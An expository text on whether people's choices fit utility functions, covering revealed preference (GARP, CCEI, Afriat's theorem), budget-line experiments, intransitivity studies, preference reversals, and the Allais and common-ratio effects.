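We can't ban all redescription, because some of it is accurate. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) imagines a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. If the only outcomes are "an apple" and "no apple", she ranks "no apple" higher in the first case and "an apple" higher in the second, so no utility function fits her choices. Her choices make sense, though, because she likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one. For her, "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different outcomes.

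Sen himself argues more broadly that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent from the choices alone, because consistency depends on her objectives, values or norms. The guest may still be maximising. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that maximising can take account of how a person chooses as well as what she gets, but that economists then have to change the regularities they usually expect in her choices.

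A menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's cases, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but she has learned something about her host. We can explain her choice by describing the visit as she now expects it to be, without supposing that she cares about menus.

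### Broome's rule and what it costs

Broome proposed a rule that accepts the guest's defence but not every defence. Under this rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Not wanting to deprive others is a good reason to care whether an apple is the last one. If the day of the week gives Anna no reason to care which drink she has, tea on Monday is the same outcome as tea on Wednesday, and her preferences still form a cycle. Maurice's case depends on whether it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, and Broome takes no position on whether Maurice is rational.

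Broome also offers a version that lets us split outcomes as finely as we like but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when they have no good reason to prefer one. If Maurice has to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, the top and bottom rows of his table must get the same number. The numbers for Rome and mountaineering would then have to fit between two equal numbers, which is impossible, so his preferences are cyclic again.

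Both versions make transitivity a real constraint again, but only by judging people's reasons. David Hume held that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's finger. Many decision theorists hold a moderate form of this view, which Broome describes in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). They allow any single preference but reject some combinations, such as cycles. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Without a rule for when outcomes count as different, people's choices can never form a cycle. But either of his rules implies that some single preferences are unreasonable, such as a groundless preference between two ways of staying at home. Mamou disagrees. He thinks decision theory assumes a description that captures everything the person cares about, and that we need a separate theory to explain how people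 arrive at such descriptions.

Two experimenters testing whether people have utility functions could watch the same person make the same choices and disagree about whether she has broken an axiom, because one thinks regret is a good reason for a preference and the other doesn't. Watching her make more choices wouldn't settle their disagreement.

The philosopher James Dreier suggested relying on the person's actual reasons instead. Someone who left the last apple because they were muddled shouldn't be excused on grounds of politeness. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares what mountaineering is being compared with, and if Maurice just hadn't noticed the cycle, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. But the question has to be about the right comparison. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed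 at home. She distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, rather than two ways of staying at home, so questions about mountaineering would miss her reason. Baccelli and Mongin think that asking can work in simple cases like the apple, but doubt that people could confirm a theorist's way of dividing up the outcomes of a complicated lottery.

### What makes the claim testable

Experimenters need to decide what counts as an outcome before they see the choices, but they can run a test without settling the dispute about reasons. The guest's behaviour is consistent with a utility function if they treat "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different outcomes, but if they treat them as the same, it refutes the claim that she has a utility function over those outcomes. A utility function might still fit her values, since the description may have left out something she cares about. Experimenters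 can make such an omission less likely by letting people choose in private, so that manners matter less, and by telling them that the menus are random, so that they can't infer anything about the options from the menu.

A redescription made afterwards can still be worth testing if it makes new predictions. If the guest left the last apple to be polite, she should take it when she is alone. If Maurice is worried about looking like a coward, he should be more willing to stay at home when nobody will find out. If either prediction fails, we have good reason to reject the explanation it came from.

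We also have to use the same function on every occasion. If Anna can have a new utility function each day, a cycle in her choices over three days doesn't refute the claim that she maximises utility. A person may want soup in winter and salad in summer. We can allow for such changes in taste by including the season in the description of the meal, as long as we do so in advance and then use one function for all seasons.

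The test has to be hard enough that someone choosing at random would probably fail it. Suppose we offer someone every pair from a set of drinks, once each, and they pick by tossing a coin. With three drinks there are eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so the coin-tosser looks consistent three times out of four. With n drinks, the number of patterns is 2 raised to the number of pairs, and n! of them fit a ranking.

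| Number of drinks | Number of choices | Chance that coin-tossing fits a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | about 12% |
| 6 | 15 | about 2% |
| 7 | 21 | about 0.2% |

An experiment can include many choices and still be unable to refute utility maximisation. If we offer a hundred pairs with no drink in common, every pattern of choices fits some ranking. Shopping records raise the same difficulty, since purchases can conflict only if a shopper could have afforded on one occasion what she bought on another. Economists check such records using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

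Finally, the function should predict choices that we didn't use to construct it. Clara's answers about $40 and $60 couldn't have refuted the claim that she has an expected-utility function, because some pair of numbers would have fitted almost anything she said. Her choice between the coin flip and the 60 percent ticket was the first that could have refuted it. A function with as many adjustable numbers as there are observations will always fit those observations well. People also make mistakes, so a good test allows for some errors, but a loose enough theory of error can explain away any failed prediction.

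### Definitions from weakest to strongest

How much we fix in advance determines which claim we are testing. The loosest definition lets the utility function depend on anything in a person's history. Stricter definitions fix the options she is choosing between, require her to rank lotteries by their average utility, or limit what the outcomes may include.

Suppose Anna has $1,000 and prefers a certain gain of $100 to a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Later she has $1,200 and prefers a coin toss to lose $200 or nothing over a certain loss of $100. Both times she is choosing between ending up with $1,100 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $1,200. An expected-utility function over wealth alone depends only on how much money she ends up with, so it can't fit both preferences. A function of gains and losses could fit them, so Anna may still have an expected-utility function over more detailed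 outcomes.

Risk-neutrality about money also requires every extra dollar to add the same utility. Risk-neutrality about lives requires every extra life saved to add the same utility, and a person can be risk-neutral about lives but not about money. The examples below assume that people strictly prefer what they choose, because an indifferent person could pick either option without violating any of the definitions.

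| Definition | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Any function of the person's whole history | None, because we can always give 1 to what she did and 0 to everything else |
| An ordinal function over fixed options | She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea |
| An expected-utility function over fixed outcomes | Clara is indifferent between $40 and a 50 percent ticket for $100, and between $60 and a 70 percent ticket, but prefers an even chance of $40 or $60 to a 60 percent ticket |
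| An expected-utility function over wealth alone | With $1,000, Anna prefers a certain gain of $100 to an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; with $1,200, she prefers an even chance of losing $200 or nothing to a certain loss of $100 |
| Risk-neutrality about money or lives | For money, she prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing; for lives, she prefers saving 100 people for certain to an even chance of saving 200 or nobody |

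## Do people's choices fit any fixed utility function?

The weakest testable claim is that a person keeps to one ranking of a fixed set of options, whatever her attitude to risk. Economists test this by looking at what people buy, and psychologists by offering people the same options in different pairs, menus and questions. People's choices come fairly close to fitting a single ranking while they repeat one task, but the ranking often shifts when the question or the menu changes.

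### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and Anna spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer what she bought, because she could have had the other bundle and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit. The next week, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

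| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, pears $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Apples $2, pears $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

Each bundle is now revealed to be better than the other, so no pair of numbers fits both purchases.

GARP excludes cycles like this of any length. Buying a bundle reveals that the buyer considers it at least as good as any other bundle that cost no more at the time, and strictly better than any that cost less. A chain of these comparisons violates GARP if it leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict comparison.

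A single slip among hundreds of purchases is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, we pretend the shopper had only a fraction of the money she spent and compare the other bundles with this smaller budget. If Anna had had only $8 instead of $10, the bundle she passed up would have used all of it, so neither purchase would count as strictly better and the cycle would disappear. With more than $8, the cycle would return. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, and a common interpretation is that she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

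One bad cycle can lower the CCEI of someone who is otherwise consistent, while many tiny cycles barely affect it. A shopper can also violate GARP and still get a perfect score, as Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) show with an example in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*. At prices (2, 1) she buys (4, 4) for 12 when (2, 5) would have cost 9. At prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 5) for 12 when (4, 4) would also have cost 12. These purchases violate GARP, but the tiniest cut to her budget breaks the cycle, so her CCEI is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every index either misses some violations or jumps when the data barely change.

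### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the shopper could have been maximising some utility function. The theorem assumes that she is never satiated, meaning that whatever bundle she has, she would prefer some slightly different one. Without this assumption, a constant utility function would fit any purchases.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a modern statement of the theorem. For any finite record of prices and purchases, these three claims are either all true or all false:

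- A complete and transitive ranking that is never satiated explains every purchase.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- A continuous, concave utility function that always rises with quantity explains every purchase.

A concave function gives a half-and-half mixture of two bundles at least the average of their utilities. Surprisingly, any choices that fit the theorem's first claim also fit the third, although the third appears to assume much more. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, calls this the theorem's best-known implication.

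For example, suppose a man likes apples and likes pears but can't stand having both in the bowl. His utility is the larger of the two quantities, so ten apples are worth 10, ten pears are worth 10, and five of each are worth only 5. This function isn't concave. He spends all his money on whichever fruit is cheaper. A woman who finds the two fruits interchangeable does the same, but her utility, apples plus pears, is concave. Purchases at fixed prices therefore can't show whether he has his tastes or hers. A choice between six apples and a bowl with five of each would distinguish them, because he would take the apples and she would take the bowl. But a shopper at fixed prices never has only those two options, because anyone who can afford five of each can also afford ten of the cheaper fruit.

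The proof also shows how to build a utility function from the purchases. Suppose Anna had bought 6 apples and 2 pears in the first week, and 2 apples and 6 pears in the second. Each purchase cost $10 when the other would have cost $14, so they don't conflict. For x apples and y pears, one function that fits is

U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y.

These are the bundle's costs at each week's prices. Both purchases score 10. Anything else Anna could have afforded in the first week cost at most $10 at that week's prices, so it scores at most 10. The same is true of the second week.

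With more purchases, each purchase t gets a number uₜ and a positive multiplier λₜ. The utility of a bundle is then the smallest value, over all the purchases, of

uₜ + λₜ × (cost of the bundle at the prices for t − amount spent on t).

This works if each purchase's number is no higher than the value any other purchase's formula gives for that purchase. We can always find such numbers if the purchases satisfy GARP. For Anna's original, contradictory purchases, we would need u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Then u₁ and u₂ would each have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

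### Twenty-five budget lines

In ordinary shopping records, purchases often have few chances to conflict. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, point out that someone who passes a consistency test with ten purchases may be consistent, or may not have had enough chances to fail. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the budgets themselves.

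Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such an experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the computer drew a random straight line on a graph, and the subject clicked somewhere on it to choose how many points to put in a blue account and how many in a red one. The slope of the line determined how many blue points she gave up for each additional red one. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and she earned only the points in that account. At the end, she received her earnings from one randomly chosen round, at four points to the euro.

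The GARP test treats blue and red points as two goods, like apples and pears. Cautious people who divide their points almost equally can pass, and so can bold people who put nearly everything in the cheaper account.

The average CCEI was 0.881, so removing the violations required cutting budgets by about 12 percent on average. Choi and colleagues compared this with 25,000 simulated subjects who picked points on the lines at random. The simulated subjects averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP at least once. The human average was about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. Just under 23 percent of the people had no violations, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a conventional threshold for being close enough to consistent. By another measure, an average of about 22 of each person's 25 choices could be kept without any conflict.

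Two American panels later did the same kind of task, one in a 2016 study by Carvalho and colleagues and the other in a 2019 study by Carvalho and Silverman. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) analysed all three data sets together in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*. About 19 percent of subjects in the 2016 panel (207 of 1,116) and 22 percent in the 2019 panel (313 of 1,421) had perfect scores. The median score in the 2016 panel was 0.889, compared with 0.930 in the Dutch panel. An earlier laboratory version used 50 budget lines, which makes the test harder, and the 93 students and staff who took it at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

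Most people in these experiments don't fit a utility function exactly, but most are much closer to one than a random chooser would be. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, so better evidence that the scores reflect something about people is that they vary with age and household wealth. In the Dutch panel, subjects under 35 averaged 0.920 and those 65 and over averaged 0.843. Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education and several other characteristics. That estimate is imprecise, comes from a few hundred households, and doesn't show that consistency increases wealth.

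People can fail the test just because they misread the graph or missed the point they were aiming at, and they can pass it just by following a simple rule. Someone who puts all her points in the blue account every time gets a perfect score, because her choices maximise the number of blue points. But the colours shouldn't matter, since each account is equally likely to pay. If a blue point costs 1 and a red point costs 2, then 2 blue and 4 red points cost 10, while 4 blue and 2 red points give the same even chance of earning 2 or 4 and cost only 8. Putting more points in the more expensive account therefore wastes money, whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

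This kind of waste was common even among people with perfect scores. In the Dutch panel, Echenique and colleagues found that perfect scorers put more points in the dearer account in 36 percent of their choices on average, and only about 7 percent of them never did so. When Choi and colleagues required the two colours to count equally, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some of these choices are probably just imprecise clicks. Depending on the panel, between 6 and 12 percent of subjects stayed within about a point of an equal split in all 25 rounds, and anyone who aims for an equal split will sometimes land slightly on the wrong side. Still, a utility function that fits a person's clicks may not describe anything she cares about. (Whether these subjects maximise *expected* utility is a stricter question.)

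Passing the test shows only that a person was consistent within one task on one day. Her ranking might change by next month, or if the experimenters asked about the same lotteries differently. Points in two accounts are also easy to trade against each other, so the test is weak evidence of whether she has a ranking that covers friendship, health and honesty.

### Do preferences run in circles?

Psychologists have looked for cycles more directly, by offering people the same few options in pairs. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles:

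| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. He expected people to ignore that difference and pick the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in chance between A and E was easy to see, so they might prefer E to A, which would complete a cycle.

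He tested 18 students in a first session, selected eight who showed signs of this pattern, and offered them each pair 20 times over several weeks. People don't always choose the same way, so he looked at which option in each pair each student chose more often. Most of the eight showed cycles in these majority choices. The experiment became the standard evidence that people can be intransitive in a predictable way.

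Tversky's evidence for intransitive preferences is weaker than it looks. A student who only slightly prefers one of two gambles may still pick the other in 11 of 20 trials by chance. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test. They found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students, even though Tversky had selected the students because they seemed intransitive.

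*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raised a deeper objection, that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. Suppose Anna's ranking of drinks depends on her mood. On a third of days it is tea, coffee, water; on another third it is coffee, water, tea; and on the rest it is water, tea, coffee. She picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each on two days out of three. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day.

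Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore asked whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed frequencies. A single ranking can include at most two of Anna's three majority preferences, so in any mixture the three frequencies add up to at most 2. Anna's add up to 2, so they fit. If someone chose according to the cycle every time, the frequencies would add up to 3, which no mixture could produce. Regenwetter's team reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

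Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, objected that the frequencies can also hide real cycles. If Anna's preferences formed a cycle in one direction on half of the days and in the reverse direction on the rest, she would choose each drink in every pair half the time. The three frequencies would add up to only 1.5, so she would pass the test even though her preferences were never transitive.

Even if the mixture explanation is right, it keeps choices transitive by giving up a *fixed* utility function, since Anna has a different ranking each day. The 1985 reanalysis is more relevant to whether one function is enough. If a person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair, her majority choices should be transitive. The data for seven of Tversky's eight students are consistent with this, but 20 trials per pair were too few to rule out a weak tendency to cycle.

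### Choosing and pricing

Clearer evidence against a fixed ranking comes from asking about the same options in two ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets, where one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. They separately asked for the lowest price at which people would sell each bet. Of 173 subjects, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

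Tversky and Richard Thaler describe a later example in *Preference Reversals* (1990). The safer bet gave an 8/9 chance of $4, and the long shot a 1/9 chance of $40. When choosing between them, 71 percent of the subjects took the safer bet, but 67 percent put a higher price on the long shot. At least 38 percent must therefore have chosen the safer bet but priced the long shot higher.

The effect persisted when people had money at stake, although the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who tested this in a 1979 experiment, had suspected it would disappear. When subjects playing for real money chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one about 70 percent of the time.

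A reversal might mean that the person's choices form a cycle, or that her prices don't match her choices. Suppose she chooses the safer bet over the long shot but asks $3.50 for the safer bet and $5 for the long shot. We can tell which explanation fits by having her choose between each bet and a certain $4. If she chooses the long shot over the $4, and the $4 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she chooses the $4 over the long shot, she priced the long shot higher than she valued it when choosing.

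Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran this test in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Only about 10 percent of the reversals involved a cycle of choices, and nearly two-thirds came solely from overpricing the long shot. Tversky and his co-authors think people give more weight to the size of the prize when they answer in dollars.

These results count against a fixed utility function over bets, even if people don't choose in circles. Most of these subjects could have had one ranking for choosing and another for pricing. Each ranking might be consistent on its own, so an experimenter who used only one kind of question would find nothing wrong. To know which bet such a person values more, we have to decide whether to believe her choices or her prices.

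### Adding an option that hardly anyone wants

A fixed ranking also implies that adding a new option can't make an old one more popular. If Anna ranks $6 above a pen, she might switch from the $6 to a third option when we add one, but she shouldn't switch to the pen. Likewise, for a crowd of people with different rankings, or one person whose ranking changes with her mood, adding an option can lower the pen's share of choices but can't raise it.

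Itamar Simonson and Tversky tested this in *Choice in Context* (1992). They offered one group of people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. A second group could also choose a plainly less attractive pen. Only 2 percent took it, but the share who chose the elegant pen rose to 46 percent. In another comparison, 43 percent of people chose a $180 microwave oven over a $110 one. When people could also choose a $200 oven, of the same brand as the $180 one but at a smaller discount, 13 percent did. The share who chose the $180 oven rose to 60 percent.

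The groups were fairly small, so a ten-point rise like the one for the pen could be partly luck. The effect also depends on how experimenters present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin report 38 studies in which the effect typically disappeared when people could see or taste the options instead of comparing them by numbers in a table.

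Someone who chooses the elegant pen only when a worse one is beside it might still have a fixed utility function over more detailed outcomes. Perhaps she learns from the worse pen that the elegant one is unusually good, much as Sen's visitor learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. If so, suppose we let people try both pens before showing either group its menu. They would have nothing left to learn from the worse pen, so adding it to the menu should no longer make them more likely to choose the elegant one.

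## Do people maximise expected utility when outcomes are uncertain?

A person can rank every lottery consistently and still have no expected-utility function, because her ranking may violate independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of lotteries that he thought would reveal such violations. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters replaced with $1 million and $5 million.

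### The Allais problem

In the first pair, Anna chooses between A, $1 million for certain, and B, which gives a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second pair, C gives an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and D gives a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a sure fortune, but when they will probably win nothing whichever they choose, a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower seems acceptable for a prize five times as large.

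No expected-utility function fits both choices. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so we can give winning nothing a utility of 0. If Anna prefers A to B, then

u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M).

But if she prefers D to C, then 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M), which is the opposite. This contradiction holds no matter how cautious Anna is or how much she would enjoy the money.

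We can see the role of independence by imagining that one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $1M | $5M | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1M | $1M |
| D | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Within each pair, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option Anna takes, so independence requires her to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. She should therefore choose A and C, or B and D.

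Allais's second example scales down the chances of winning. In a version by Kahneman and Tversky, people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but they also choose a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The first choice implies that u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u($3,000) > 0.2 u($4,000), which contradicts the second choice. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because both chances shrink by the same ratio. The second pair is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of playing the first, and under the independence axiom this shouldn't change which option is better.

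### How robust the patterns are

Both patterns became standard evidence against expected utility, but the early evidence came mostly from choices involving large imaginary prizes. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the Allais pattern is "fragile". The pattern was clearly more common than its reverse (choosing B and C) in 38 experiments, the reverse was clearly more common in 16, and neither was clearly more common in the other 27.

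The Allais pattern tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state each lottery as a simple list of probabilities instead of a series of stages. It tends to reverse when the risky option takes probability from the middle prize and divides it equally between the top prize and nothing. (In Allais's own example, option B takes 11 points from $1 million and gives 10 of them to $5 million.)

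Three of the studies that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed show how large these effects can be. In 1989, John Conlisk used the original prizes, both in the usual form and in three stages. In 2012, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared hypothetical prizes in the millions with small real prizes in a representative Dutch sample. In 2013, Blavatskyy tested 70 students with an equal split of the probability.

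| Experiment | People | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, simple lotteries | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, three stages | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Huck and Müller, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 74% | 18% | 7% |
| Blavatskyy, real prizes up to about $34, equal split | 70 | 51% | 4% | 44% |

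In the last experiment, the middle prize was worth about two-fifths of the top one. Students who showed the reverse pattern turned down the certain middle prize for a gamble with a 25 percent chance of the top prize, a 50 percent chance of the middle one and a 25 percent chance of nothing. They then preferred a 50 percent chance of the middle prize to a 25 percent chance of the top one.

These results weaken the claim that people have a general preference for certainty, but they don't show that people maximise expected utility. The reverse pattern also violates independence, and in two-thirds of the experiments one pattern was more common than the other. The proportions also don't measure how often real decisions violate the theory, because experimenters chose the lotteries, often expecting them to produce violations.

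The common-ratio effect is somewhat more reliable. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found it in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no clear effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The biggest influence was how far the experimenters scaled down the chances. Reducing the ratio from a quarter to Allais's hundredth made the effect about 13 percentage points more likely. Describing the options as simple lotteries instead of in stages made it about 21 points more likely.

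Large real prizes are the hardest case to study, because researchers can't afford to offer each participant $5 million. Among experiments with real money, the Allais pattern was more common in those with larger prizes. The estimate for the common-ratio effect is in the opposite direction, but it is too imprecise to rely on once we allow for similarities between experiments from the same country. We therefore have little evidence on how people would choose if the million-dollar prizes were real.

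### Could the violations be slips?

In Conlisk's first experiment, 50 percent of subjects chose consistently with expected utility, the same rate we would expect if they had tossed a coin for each choice. But coin tosses would produce the two inconsistent patterns equally often, and Conlisk's subjects showed one of them six times as often as the other.

Suppose instead that people maximise expected utility but make mistakes more often when two options have nearly equal expected utility. In the Allais problem, A's advantage over B is 0.11 u($1M) − 0.10 u($5M), and C's advantage over D is the same. Mistakes should therefore be equally likely in both choices. The two inconsistent patterns should again be equally common, so this kind of error can't explain Conlisk's result.

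Slips can explain part of the common-ratio effect. Scaling the chances down to a quarter also makes the difference in expected utility a quarter as large, and the economist Graham Loomes has argued that this makes slips more likely in the second choice. Suppose Ben slightly prefers the $3,000 option in both pairs, but picks it 90 percent of the time in the first pair and only 60 percent of the time in the second. Ben will show the common-ratio pattern 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of the time and its reverse only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent of the time, even though his preferences fit an expected-utility function. Slips would also help explain why the effect grows as experimenters scale the chances down further.

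To tell whether Ben really prefers the 20 percent chance of $4,000, we could offer him the second pair many times. If he chose it only by mistake, he should still choose the $3,000 option more than half the time. A single choice from each of many people is harder to interpret. If most people slightly prefer the $3,000 option and a large minority strongly prefer the $4,000 one, mistakes by the first group can produce a majority for $4,000 in the second pair.

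### Tests on budget lines

Allais chose his lotteries to expose violations of expected utility. The budget experiments, in which people divide points between accounts that may or may not pay out, test the theory more broadly. Economists can now check whether such choices are consistent with expected utility without assuming any formula for the utility function.

Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay, and a subject puts 2 points in one and 4 in the other when she could have had 1 and 6. If she maximises expected utility, then u(2) + u(4) must be at least u(1) + u(6). Each budget line allows infinitely many other divisions of the points, and each gives a similar inequality. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) prove in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* that it is enough to check divisions in which each amount is either zero or one that the subject chose at some point in the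 experiment. If she chose (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three lines, a computer only has to look for utilities for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 that rise with the amount and satisfy a short list of inequalities. If there are none, no expected-utility function of any shape fits her choices.

Polisson and his co-authors applied the test to the 93 Berkeley subjects, who had each made 50 choices. Sixteen satisfied GARP exactly, but only two fitted expected utility exactly. They then allowed for small mistakes by shrinking the budgets, as the CCEI does. At an efficiency of 0.9, which allows waste of up to 10 percent, 75 subjects (81 percent) passed GARP, and 48 of those 75 (64 percent) also fitted expected utility. Random choices would almost never fit expected utility this well, even among those that passed GARP.

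When the accounts were equally likely to pay, 30 of the 38 subjects who passed GARP also fitted expected utility, but when one account was twice as likely to pay as the other, only 18 of 37 did. A 2019 revision of the paper by Polisson and colleagues added other experiments, including the Dutch panel. Almost 60 percent of the Dutch subjects passed GARP at 0.9, and across the experiments about half of those who passed also fitted expected utility.

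Echenique and colleagues found much less support for expected utility. Of the 3,724 people in their Dutch and American panels, only five made choices that exactly fitted an expected-utility function with risk aversion. The two papers' results differ partly because one comes from an exact test and the other from an approximate one, since hardly anyone passes the exact test in either paper. They also differ partly because one paper studied students and the other the general population, and the two teams measure near misses differently.

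Echenique and his co-authors ask how badly a person would have to misread the prices for her choices to fit risk-averse maximisation. When both accounts are equally likely to pay out, a risk-averse maximiser puts more points in whichever is cheaper. Suppose a blue point costs 1, a red point costs 3, and a subject buys 49 blue points and 51 red ones. She spends 202, but swapping the colours would give her the same chances for 198. She has wasted only 2 percent of her money, so her score on the budget measure hardly suffers. Yet her choice fits risk-averse maximisation only if she thought red points cost no more than blue ones, when they cost three times as much.

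On this second measure, the median Dutch subject must have misjudged the relative price by a factor of about 3.7 in at least one round. The measure depends on a person's worst round, so one careless click can give a bad score to someone whose other choices were consistent. The budget measure, however, can miss choices that make little sense but waste almost no money. Echenique and his co-authors also ran a statistical test that allowed for plausible misreadings of the prices. It rejected expected utility for at most 30 percent of the Dutch subjects and at most 11 and 21 percent of the two American panels. They warn that these results depend heavily on how much misreading one considers plausible.

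A harder experiment suggests that violations of independence are often not the main reason people depart from expected utility. In *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), people made 50 choices that divided money among three equally likely accounts instead of two. Nobody fitted expected utility exactly. At an efficiency of 0.95, 63 percent fitted some utility function, but only 28 percent fitted one that respects dominance, and 16 percent fitted expected utility. Respecting dominance means ranking one lottery above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Someone violates dominance by putting more points in a more expensive account than in a cheaper one that is at least as likely to pay.

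So most subjects violated requirements of expected utility that are more basic than independence. This is a problem for the usual alternatives, which weaken independence but keep dominance. Theories that allow cyclic preferences did no better. With three accounts, a subject's choices could form a cycle without any two directly contradicting each other, but every inconsistent subject had at least one pair that did.

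We shouldn't conclude that independence holds for the more careful subjects. About 43 percent of those who respected dominance at the 0.95 threshold still made choices that didn't fit expected utility. Budget experiments also use small prizes and rarely offer choices likely to produce the Allais pattern.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, assigns numbers to outcomes as expected utility does, but averages them differently. It ranks a lottery's outcomes from best to worst and uses a rising function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, to turn probabilities into weights. The weight of an outcome is

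w(chance of that outcome or a better one) − w(chance of a better one).

The lottery's value is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its weight. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose instead that Anna squares the probabilities, so w(p) = p², and that her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. In option B, the chance of $5 million is 0.10, so its weight is 0.01. The chance of at least $1 million is 0.99, so the weight of $1 million is 0.9801 − 0.01 = 0.9701. The table compares the results with expected utility.

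| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09 | 0.01 × 2 + 0.9701 × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.0121 × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |

With these utilities, an expected-utility maximiser chooses B and D, but Anna chooses A and D. Squaring the probability gives the last percentage point before certainty much more weight than a percentage point lower down. Raising the chance of winning something from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.0021.

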